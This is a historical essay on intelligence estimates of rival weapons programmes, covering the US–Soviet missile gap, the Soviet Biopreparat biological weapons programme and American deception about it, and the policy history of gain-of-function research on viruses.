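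The agencies' reasoning is clearest in their August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, published by the Office of the Historian. They could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. They sketched three possible Soviet programmes that would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA thought 400 was nearest the truth, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200.

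The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His colleagues had decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were no sites. This was reasonable in 1957, when the Americans could search very little of the Soviet Union, but it became harder to defend each year as they searched more of it and still found nothing.

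The agencies also disagreed about a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the pause meant the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought it meant the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was so bulky that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better model.

### Who gained from high numbers

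The Air Force gained most directly from high estimates, since it operated the American bombers and ICBMs and a larger Soviet force was an argument for more of them. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they also had an interest in giving lower estimates. These motives fit the pattern of the estimates but do not prove that anyone was dishonest. Garthoff notes that the State Department's analysts gave estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's, even though their department did not buy missiles.

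He also describes a general belief that it was safer to guess high, since an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. People who reasoned this way did not account for any Soviet programme that the extra American weapons might provoke.

Eisenhower's critics and defenders both drew on the secret estimates in public, according to the CIA's history. John F. Kennedy, who had attacked the administration over the missile gap, won the presidential election in November 1960, when the official forecast for the following summer was still well over 100 Soviet launchers. The claim of a gap also relied on an uneven comparison. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it compared the missiles the United States had already planned with an estimate of what the Soviet Union might build.

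### Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages". A 1989 CIA review that Garthoff reprints concludes that American analysts took him seriously because they had no photographs to contradict him. But they did not believe everything he said. In January 1960 he announced that his armed forces had about 3.6 million men, when the American estimate was 4.3 million. The CIA looked again and found that he was substantially correct.

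Khrushchev's boasts hid how few missiles he had, but they also gave Americans a reason to build more of their own. He could hardly calm American fears without admitting the shortage.

### Whether there were four missiles

Daniel Ellsberg wrote in his memoirs, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate had found "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The estimate of 21 September 1961, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), does not contain that figure. US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had "10-25 launchers from which missiles can be fired" at the United States. At the low end, they allowed that it might have only a few launchers, at its test range and perhaps at Plesetsk.

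But Ellsberg was right about the missiles. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union actually had four in 1961, and according to the CIA's history, analysts later lowered the September range. Ellsberg also wrote that the United States had about 40 ICBMs and was ahead by ten to one. Under the September estimate, its lead was at most four to one and possibly less than two to one, so officials who relied on that estimate had less reason to be relieved than he remembered.

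The forecasts in the next table are for the summer of 1961. The September figures instead describe the Soviet force at the time. The 1960 figures come partly from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers expected in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | CIA 150, Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200 |
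| June 1961 | 50–100, with individual agencies ranging from "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25, with the Air Force at about 50 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The Bulletin article criticizes the government for sidelining the Army and Navy dissents. The two services' forecast for 1961 was much better than the one the government adopted, though still more than ten times too high. Their figure of 200 for mid-1963 was close to the 209 launchers at which the Soviet force levelled off between 1963 and 1965.

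### What the satellites showed

The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in 1960, which ended the flights over its territory. The Corona reconnaissance satellites took over and could photograph far more territory than a few aircraft. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird (2013) describes both programmes as the breakthroughs that resolved the missile gap. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBM sites were most likely.

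The photographs let analysts positively identify missile complexes for the first time. The complexes looked much like the launch pads at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for. The photographs also showed that many suspected sites had no missiles, and that two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected.

The agencies could now base their forecasts on construction. For mid-1963 they forecast 75 to 125 launchers. The low figure assumed about 10 existing launchers and eight new complexes of eight launchers each (10 + 64 = 74). The high figure assumed 25 existing launchers and twelve new complexes of the same size (25 + 96 = 121). Even these forecasts were somewhat high, but they were far below the 400 or 700 forecast a year earlier.

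Ellsberg took the true number as evidence against a Soviet plan for world domination, but the September estimate supports a weaker conclusion. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and thought the Soviets had held back because their first model was too cumbersome. The decision to hold back, which the agencies dated to about 1958, shows that Soviet leaders were not in a desperate hurry, but not that they would have been content with a small force.

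### The American build-up after 1961

The correction did not stop the American build-up. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, along with a large force of missile submarines. Garthoff reports that it added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic forces between 1963 and 1967. The Soviet Union had only 209 operational ICBM launchers in 1965.

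According to Gresham, a military writer, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, initially wanted to match the new American missile force to the Soviet one. He had to rely on figures from General Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers and missiles. Gresham writes that Power was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Gresham presents this as an estimate of the Soviet force, but the Minuteman was an American missile, so it was presumably the number Power wanted to build. A force of 1,000 was about a tenth of that number, but almost five times the Soviet force of 1965.

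The United States had reasons to keep building. The September estimate had lowered the figure for the current Soviet force, but the agencies still thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Missiles in silos were also much harder to destroy than bombers parked on airfields, so they solved the problem that had worried the Gaither committee. By early 1966 McNamara was justifying the American force by its ability to deter a deliberate attack, and checking that it would still be adequate if the Soviet threat in the 1970s proved greater than expected. A force planned this way could stay large even when the Soviet force was small.

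The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967. According to Garthoff, it did so because it could increase its strength more effectively by giving each missile several warheads that could hit separate targets, not out of restraint. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for the build-up, the plans should have shrunk a great deal after 1961. The fear probably explains the hurry of the late 1950s better than the final size of the force.

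Better intelligence sometimes slowed American programmes. In the late 1960s analysts sharply reduced their forecasts of Soviet missile defences, and the United States then slowed the deployment of some weapons it had designed to overcome those defences.

### Wohlstetter's reply

In two 1974 articles, the second titled "Rivals but No 'Race'", Wohlstetter answered critics who took the missile gap as typical and blamed exaggerated American forecasts for the arms race. He compared what American defence secretaries had forecast publicly in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had repeatedly been too low. If American leaders expected fewer Soviet missiles than were deployed, exaggerated forecasts could not have been driving a race in those years.

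The secret estimates, which were released much later, support what he said about ICBMs. The figures below are again from Garthoff. The two countries' 1972 arms agreement limited the last two totals.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
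| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would do. For several years after 1964, they wrote that they did not expect the Soviets to try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this reasoning hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had decided that it needed more than 1,000 missiles to do so.

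In a reply to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books, one critic argued that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the American worst case. The estimate of October 1964 is a clear exception. Even the Air Force, which dissented with a higher forecast, expected no more than 900 launchers by 1970, and the Soviet Union built more. The argument is more persuasive for Soviet missile defences, for which the agencies forecast up to 7,000 launchers in the late 1960s, before a treaty limited each side to 100.

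Another objection is that low forecasts do not show that the Soviet build-up was independent of the American one. An analyst might forecast 700 Soviet missiles without considering how the Soviet Union would respond to 1,000 American ones. If the Soviet Union then built 1,400 to catch up, the forecast would be too low because it left out that response. The agencies did not always ignore this effect. In August 1960 they wrote that Soviet plans after 1961 would depend substantially on how American forces developed, and in September 1961 they mentioned the growing number of American missile silos.

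The evidence on Soviet motives is mixed. Soviet leaders began their large build-up when the United States was already far ahead, so the American lead may have provoked or enlarged it. But a 1976 CIA review, which Garthoff also reprints, concluded that they had chosen ambitious goals and pursued them without much concern that the United States might respond. This suggests that they were determined, but it does not explain why they chose those goals. If the agencies were right, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred missiles in 1961, so the American build-up more likely affected the size of the Soviet force than its existence.

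Wohlstetter's defenders cite missile defence as another case in which the United States held back and the Soviet Union did not. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), opponents of missile defence had promised that the Soviet Union would stop deploying more ICBMs if the United States went without it. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers stopped growing under the 1972 agreements, but the Soviet Union added about 1,000 warheads a year in the late 1970s. The United States was also adding warheads, and still had about 9,200 to the Soviet Union's 6,000 in 1980, so this is weak evidence of how the Soviet Union would have responded to real restraint.

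People also disagreed about what Wohlstetter wanted. Paul Warnke, a prominent supporter of arms control, wrote that Wohlstetter had worried that the United States was spending too little on offensive weapons. A letter in Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) replied that Wohlstetter's articles had not said this. Wohlstetter's main finding does not depend on that view, since a country can underestimate its rival and still have more weapons than it needs.

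### The direction of error

The agencies greatly overestimated Soviet ICBMs between 1957 and 1961 and underestimated them from 1963 until the end of the decade, so the two periods together do not support a general rule that governments exaggerate their rivals' weapons. According to the CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the two errors were about the same size in numbers of launchers, but the second was a far smaller share of the Soviet force. The worst forecast for 1961 was 125 times the true number, while the actual 1970 force was about twice the highest figure in the 1964 forecast.

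In the 1970s, US estimates again became too high in some respects. The earlier underestimates had made people suspicious of reassuring forecasts, and in 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The agencies themselves greatly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces in every estimate from 1974 to 1986.

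These swings make it hard to correct a forecast by assuming it is biased in a known direction. Someone who had learned from the missile gap to cut every estimate would have been badly wrong by 1970. Photographs largely solved the problem of counting existing missiles, and estimates for the current year and the next one or two were usually good after 1961. Five-year forecasts still depended on guesses about Soviet leaders' decisions, some of which had probably not been made yet. People who make the racing argument need these longer forecasts, because they have to start building before the rival's weapons appear.

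## Biological weapons and Biopreparat

Satellites let American analysts count Soviet missile sites, but they were little help with biological weapons, which spread living organisms or toxins to cause disease. The laboratories and factories where these weapons are developed look much like civilian ones. Governments therefore had to rely on defectors, rumours and guesses, and they seriously overestimated some rival programmes and underestimated others.

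### Wartime intelligence on Germany and Japan

During the Second World War, the Allies misjudged the biological weapons programmes of both Germany and Japan. According to Cross and Carus, they overestimated how advanced German weapons were and seem to have had no idea of the extent of the Japanese programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) states that Germany had no offensive programme and at most a rudimentary defensive one, but Cross and Carus write that the SS did some offensive work in defiance of Hitler's orders. Japan had a large programme based in Manchuria and was the only country to use biological weapons on a large scale during the war, against the Chinese.

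Britain started its biological weapons programme in 1937. The United States began to consider one in 1942 and set it up the next year. Historians disagree about how far intelligence on Germany influenced the American decision. Cross and Carus treat the reports of German work as a justification rather than a cause, but they accept that the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate.

Both statements can be true, because people can fear a rival without any reports about it, as Frisch and Peierls did. American officials could have wanted a means of retaliation simply because Germany had good scientists and a ruthless government. In that case the reports were mostly a justification, but fear of Germany was still a real motive.

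The American programme continued after the defeat of the enemies that had justified it. In 1946, Clark Clifford and George Elsey, two of President Truman's advisers, told him that the country should be ready to fight the Soviet Union with atomic and biological weapons if necessary. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme with Zilinskas, quotes their memorandum in slides from the University of Maryland (2013). He also cites an October 1944 letter from Vannevar Bush and James Conant to the secretary of war, which he compares to the later American plan for international control of atomic energy. The government had therefore heard a case for controlling biological weapons before it came to see the Soviet Union as its new rival.

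The Soviet Union did have a biological weapons programme, though Western intelligence agencies knew very little about it before the war. In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers who had questioned Soviet prisoners about it. Zilinskas writes that some of what the officers passed on was wrong but much of it was useful.

### A Soviet programme older than the Cold War

The Soviet government ordered work on biological weapons in a secret 1928 decree. Leitenberg notes that no other country, with the possible exception of France, had such a programme then. Soviet leaders had other reasons to take the idea seriously. German gas had killed many Russian soldiers in the First World War, and typhus infected 20 to 30 million people in Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922. The Soviet programme therefore began when there was no American programme to copy or fear.

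In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas or bacteria if enemies used them against it. Zilinskas writes that civilian leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

After 1945, the Soviet programme grew partly in response to what other countries had done. The Red Army had overrun the headquarters of the Japanese programme and captured some of its staff. Soviet leaders also learned about the joint work of the United States, Britain and Canada. A scientist from the American wartime programme published an article and a book on biological warfare. Some of the Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought these writings were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s.

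By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, said the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had kept biologists from teaching or using it until 1964.

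In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000) describes a top-secret Soviet decree of 17 August 1967 that reviewed evidence of a successful American programme in chemical and biological warfare and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. The decree suggests that at least some Soviet leaders were still paying attention to the United States. Garthoff could not obtain it and found only a reference to it in the index of a closed archive. If the reference is accurate, Soviet leaders were responding to a real programme, since the United States was then still developing, testing and producing biological weapons.

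### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. He asked for no Soviet concession in return. An American defence official later said the programme ended because the weapons lacked "military usefulness". Cross and Carus write that the United States, Britain and France all gave up biological weapons because they preferred to rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The Army destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters.

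The Soviet government did almost the opposite over the next few years.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Britain proposes a treaty banning biological weapons | Opposes the proposal |
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the American offensive programme | |
| 1970–71 | The United States destroys weapons and begins to convert its laboratories | Leading biologists urge the Central Committee of the Communist Party to fund new weapons research |
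| 1971 | | Drops its opposition to the treaty, and approves a massive expansion of its programme at the end of the year |
| April 1972 | Both sign the Biological Weapons Convention | Signs the Convention |
| April 1974 | | Creates Biopreparat |
| February 1975 | | Ratifies the Convention and states that it has no biological weapons |

The date of the Soviet expansion comes from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971. On either account, Soviet leaders had decided to break the treaty before they signed it.

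In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four to former weapons buildings that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. Nicholas Wade, who covered the visit for the magazine *Science*, reported that Petrovsky complained of its "superficiality". Wade wondered whether the visitors suspected that the research was continuing. A short tour could show only that the Army had stopped work in the buildings the group visited.

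Biopreparat was an agency that claimed to make medicines and other civilian products but ran much of the new weapons research. At its height it employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and by 1988 it had about 40 facilities in 15 cities. Cross and Carus write that most countries' biological weapons programmes had fewer than 100 staff. Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatjan Alibekov, had been Biopreparat's first deputy director. He told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that the agency had over half of the Soviet programme's personnel. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the American government's auditors, cites a Defense Department finding that Biopreparat was part of the largest offensive biological weapons programme in the world.

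The agency used two cover stories. Officials told local people and junior staff that an institute did civilian work. More trusted staff heard that it studied defenses against biological attack. Only a small group officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. Leitenberg reports that at one institute with 4,200 staff, 30 had that level of clearance, though Domaradskij thought any of the scientists could have guessed.

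### What Soviet officials believed about American cheating

Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme heard that the United States had secretly kept one too. They did not all have the same reasons to believe it.

| Who | What they heard or believed | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists at military institutes | The Americans were breaking the treaty, so the Soviet Union had to defend itself | Briefings by the KGB, the security service |
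| Scientists at Biopreparat | The Americans were making biological weapons. Many say that nobody told them about the treaty | Occasional KGB briefings that offered no evidence |
| Generals and their planners | The Americans had moved the work to universities and companies | American publications and reports from the GRU, the military intelligence service |
| Heads of the KGB and GRU | Zilinskas thinks they knew that the American programme had ended | Raw intelligence, which included false reports planted by the FBI |
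| Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 | The Americans had a programme too | A memorandum from the official in charge of the arms industry |

Some scientists found the KGB briefings crude and biased but had little chance to check them. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the Convention had come into force but left out the Convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them.

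The idea that the Americans had hidden the work in civilian institutions had some basis. According to a US Army report to Congress, the American programme before 1969 had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 companies. A Soviet analyst who knew this could reasonably wonder whether all that research had stopped when the Army closed its own laboratories. Biopreparat was a supposedly civilian organisation that hid Soviet weapons work, so its managers may have found it easy to imagine that the Americans were doing the same.

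Soviet officials also misread American publications. In 1970 an American military journal printed a speculative article about a future kind of biological weapon. Zilinskas explains that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that American research on "genetic weapons" had been going on for a long time. They cited Pentagon budget documents from before and just after Nixon's decision.

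But some people who repeated the charge had reasons to do so whether or not they believed it. Zilinskas writes that the GRU routinely exaggerated American military strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons. The Soviet government had also invented such stories before. During the Korean War it accused the United States of using biological weapons, and Leitenberg cites 1953 Central Committee documents that explain how the charges were fraudulent. Soviet statements about American cheating are therefore weak evidence of what Soviet leaders privately thought.

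It is hard to tell what the top Soviet leaders believed in 1971, because all the Soviet documents on the programme from that time are still secret. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services "undoubtedly" had access to information showing that the American programme had ended. But the FBI had been supplying them with false information that it was continuing, so this is less certain than he suggests.

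### The American deception operation

From about 1965 to mid-1971, American agencies fed the Soviet Union false information about biological weapons. Their best-known channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans. At first the agencies wanted to mislead Soviet intelligence about which weapons the United States was choosing. After Nixon's announcement, the false reports included a claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme.

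According to Leitenberg, the operation ended almost by accident. In mid-1971 the FBI told a group of State Department officials about it, and one of them alerted the National Security Council, which advises the president. A committee under Henry Kissinger was supposed to oversee covert operations, but did not see all of the FBI's. Leitenberg could not establish how the deception ended. If Polyakov and the other sources stopped sending such reports, the earlier ones would have stayed in Soviet files uncorrected.

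The deception came to light only after a remark by Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet defector, led the CIA to study what the Soviets had believed after 1969. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake by the United States". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons program.

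False reports of a secret American programme may have influenced the Soviet expansion, given the timing. They reached Moscow for about a year and a half after Nixon's announcement, and the Central Committee approved the expansion within months of the last ones. But Leitenberg found no mention of the reports in any of the Politburo documents he could see or in any account of the 1971 decision, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of them.

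This silence does not rule out an effect. The documents most likely to mention the reports are still closed, and most of the people interviewed were scientists who would not have seen secret intelligence from a GRU source. A better reason to doubt that the deception caused the expansion is that the Soviet government had other grounds for suspicion. In 1967, when the American programme was real, it had called for preparations to match it, and its officials could easily have gone on believing in the programme without the FBI's deception.

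The deception probably did the most harm to anyone in Moscow who was trying to find out the truth. By making a nonexistent programme look real, the Americans weakened the evidence for a decision that their own president had announced publicly. General Groves had also sent the Germans a false message in 1944, but his aim was to make a huge American programme look small.

### Scientists, generals and the race in genetics

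Fear of the United States was only one reason for the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas credits much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. In the early 1970s Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms, and Ovchinnikov could see that Soviet biology, still recovering from Lysenko, would fall further behind. He needed a great deal of money to catch up. According to Pasechnik, he wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the new methods were vital to national defence, modelling his appeal on one a physicist had made to Stalin for nuclear weapons.

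Pasechnik had not read this memorandum and knew of it only from friends. But several former weapons scientists gave Leitenberg and Zilinskas a similar account of Ovchinnikov's motives, saying that he had no personal interest in weapons research and used it to gain power and to direct money to scientists he favoured. One quoted him as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure that Ovchinnikov said this. Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who met Ovchinnikov in 1985, recorded a more respectable version, in which Ovchinnikov had won Brezhnev's personal support for modern genetics because of its value to medicine and agriculture.

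Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces. Yefim Smirnov, the general who had run the biological programme since the 1950s, was under pressure from officers who thought it was useless. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had only pretended to stop and were now using the new biology to make more powerful weapons. No record of such a conversation is available, so this is an inference from Smirnov's position and from what the GRU was reporting. It would explain how a programme close to cancellation won a huge increase in funds.

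The Politburo was unlikely to challenge an alliance between leading scientists and a senior general. Former Soviet officials said Brezhnev disliked thinking about military matters and left them to the defence ministry. Once he was known to support a policy, lower-ranking officials carried it out without asking questions.

There were also strategic arguments for the programme. Around 1970 the General Staff thought the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, and it was also preparing for a possible war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Many of the former scientists thought the biological weapons were meant for China. Others described plans to use them against Americans who had survived a nuclear war. But these scientists were repeating what they had heard from military colleagues, and Leitenberg thinks nobody outside the defence ministry knows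 what the weapons were for. He suggests the programme may simply have "run amok", with enormous research and production but few worked-out ideas about how to use the results.

Leitenberg also lists opportunity, rather than fear, as a possible motive. If Soviet leaders believed that the American programme had ended, they may have seen a chance to gain an advantage that no other country had. If so, better information about the United States would not have stopped the expansion and might have made it more attractive.

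The evidence favours the scientists' ambitions and Smirnov's interests as the main reasons for the timing. Fear of American weapons is a weaker explanation, because the Soviet programme was drifting in the 1960s, when the United States was openly working on such weapons, and grew enormously after the Americans had stopped. A false belief that the Americans were cheating could explain why the programme survived, but hardly why it grew so much. The new methods in genetics and the people who wanted to fund them explain the growth better. Leitenberg adds that the defence ministry was not enthusiastic about the decision and partly kept to its older methods, which suggests that the scientists were pushing harder than the soldiers.

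The Soviet programme therefore began independently and grew after the war because of other countries' work. Its expansion in the 1970s was mostly independent of what the Americans were actually doing, though their earlier programme and their deception made it easier to justify.

### The same claim in Moscow and Washington

The belief that rivals would make biological weapons anyway was wrong about the United States but right about the Soviet Union. By 1971, Nixon had already ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to end its own. The Soviet government kept its programme for about two decades longer, in violation of a treaty it had helped to negotiate.

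Soviet and American officials could not have used their own country's conduct to judge whether the other side would build biological weapons anyway. In the same years, a Soviet official who assumed that the Americans would behave as his own government did would have believed in an American programme that no longer existed, while an American who made the same assumption about the Soviets would have missed the largest biological weapons programme in history.

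The American's warning needs qualifying because the United States renounced its weapons while its agents were telling Moscow that it had kept them. The history therefore does not show how Soviet leaders would have responded to an honest renunciation. Their strong domestic motives suggest that they would have gone ahead anyway, but an honest American record might have given the officers who wanted to end the programme a better argument.

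### Whether renunciation served the United States

The renunciation did not stop the Soviet programme, but it was not necessarily a mistake. The argument for racing also assumes that building the weapon would prevent or reduce the harm from a rival's weapon. American biological weapons would have done little to help, because they could not protect anyone from infection and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation against a biological attack. The Convention also allowed the United States to continue research on vaccines and other defences.

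Against a limited biological attack, an American threat to retaliate with biological weapons might have been more believable than a nuclear threat. But in the war that most worried the Soviet General Staff, the two sides would have fired their nuclear missiles first. Deterrence would already have failed, so an American stock of biological weapons could hardly have deterred a biological attack on the survivors.

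Continuing the American programme would also have had drawbacks. Soviet scientists had learned a great deal from American publications and tests, and Leitenberg notes that Biopreparat's main lines of research followed identifiable trends in the American programme before 1969. More American work would probably have given Soviet scientists more to copy. It would also have let the KGB truthfully report an active American programme in its briefings.

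After signing the treaty, Moscow could not admit to having biological weapons, so it could not use them to deter anyone. Zilinskas points out that Soviet leaders gave up deterrence in return for the possibility of surprise. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding that Moscow end the programme.

The most serious argument against renunciation is that the Soviet Union gained weapons the West did not know about. Zilinskas writes that every NATO country would have been poorly defended against them. But this danger came mainly from bad intelligence, which keeping an American arsenal would not have improved. Cross and Carus quote a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, as calling the failure to assess the Soviet programme accurately the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold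 War.

One warning came in 1979, when an anthrax epidemic broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Leitenberg counts six or seven formal American protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan, to which Soviet officials replied that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. The Reagan administration weakened its case by also accusing the Soviet Union of making a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain". Leitenberg found that the Soviet programme had never produced toxins of that type. At the time, American officials had not detected most of the actual Soviet programme.

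The United States was right to renounce biological weapons in 1969, given what Americans knew then, and the decision still looks right now that historians know about Biopreparat. But the government did too little afterwards to find out whether the Soviet Union had done the same.

### The defectors

The West learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates his defection to Britain to late October 1989, while Zilinskas dates it to March of that year. Pasechnik described a huge system that was using genetic engineering to develop new weapons, and the British passed his account to the Americans.

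In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information about biological weapons with the Americans, according to Central Committee documents that Hoffman obtained from a former official's papers. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the government's statements that it had never had such weapons, and the ministry withdrew the suggestion a day later.

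On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the programme. Hoffman calls the memorandum very selective. According to Leitenberg, Zaikov also told Gorbachev in it that the United States was doing the same. When Alibek brought the official reply to the protest to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

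Gorbachev told Western leaders that his country had no biological weapons but that he had heard the Americans did. If his memoirs and the Soviet records are accurate, President Bush did not firmly deny it and said he wasn't sure. More than twenty years after Nixon's announcement, Bush had apparently failed to reassure Gorbachev, though his own officials could have told him the answer.

Soviet leaders had begun to worry about discovery well before Pasechnik left. By November 1986 the Politburo was setting dates for destroying the stockpiles, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The defence ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions. The prospect of inspection had more effect on the stockpiles than any news about the United States had, but it did not stop advanced research.

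### The visits of 1991

British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. The Soviet side insisted on visits in return. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that the Soviets had assumed the United States kept its programme despite the treaty. In December 1991, Alibek and his colleagues visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of American research, and other sites where the Army had once developed or made biological weapons.

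In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote that he saw nothing resembling a weapons programme during the delegation's visits to American sites, and that he came home convinced the United States had none. He wrote that military officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation's report to accuse the Americans of having one. Alibek published this account after moving to the United States, where it was welcome, and a few visits could not rule out a secret programme elsewhere.

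His superiors' behaviour supports his account, though. The Soviet Union broke up two weeks after the visit began, and early in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to Western governments that the Soviets had lied. According to Leitenberg, two of the programme's leaders, General Valentin Yevstigneev and Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, recommended that Russia continue it. The United States was no longer the main enemy and their own delegation had found no American programme, so fear of the United States can't have been their only reason. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, but the defence ministry kept its biological institutes closed to outsiders. Alibek had already resigned, and he defected to the United States that autumn.

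## Gain-of-function research on viruses

Most gain-of-function research is civilian, and researchers usually publish their results, whereas Biopreparat's scientists worked in secret to make weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), organisms often gain new abilities naturally, and scientists can also cause this experimentally. The public argument is about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Researchers do these experiments to learn which viruses are most dangerous and to prepare vaccines and drugs. But an altered virus could escape by accident, or somebody could copy it as a weapon.

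The inevitability premise also appears in the claim that stopping gain-of-function research would achieve little because the same viruses would appear anyway. The "rival" may be another laboratory, another country, a hostile group or natural evolution. Coming second matters less to a virologist, who can usually read the winner's results in a journal, than to a government in an arms race, which then faces an armed enemy.

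### The H5N1 controversy

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans.

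The board had no power to stop publication. It first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help "those with malevolent intent", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In March 2012, it considered revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

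In January 2012, the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop, for 60 days, any work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended the moratorium and ended it after a year. The US government then introduced a series of its own restrictions.

| Date | Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Voluntary moratorium by 39 flu researchers | Work that could make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals |
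| February 2013 | Review framework of the US health department | The department's funding of similar H5N1 work, and from August 2013 of work on H7N9, another bird flu |
| October 2014 to 2017 | US funding pause | Federally funded work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible |
| December 2017 | New review framework of the health department | Its funding of work on viruses with enhanced pandemic potential |
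| May 2024 | Government-wide review policy | Federally funded work on a wider range of dangerous pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Ended federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function work in some countries and suspended the rest |
| July 2026 | Government-wide ban on funding | Federally funded work expected to have any of seven dangerous results, in any pathogen |

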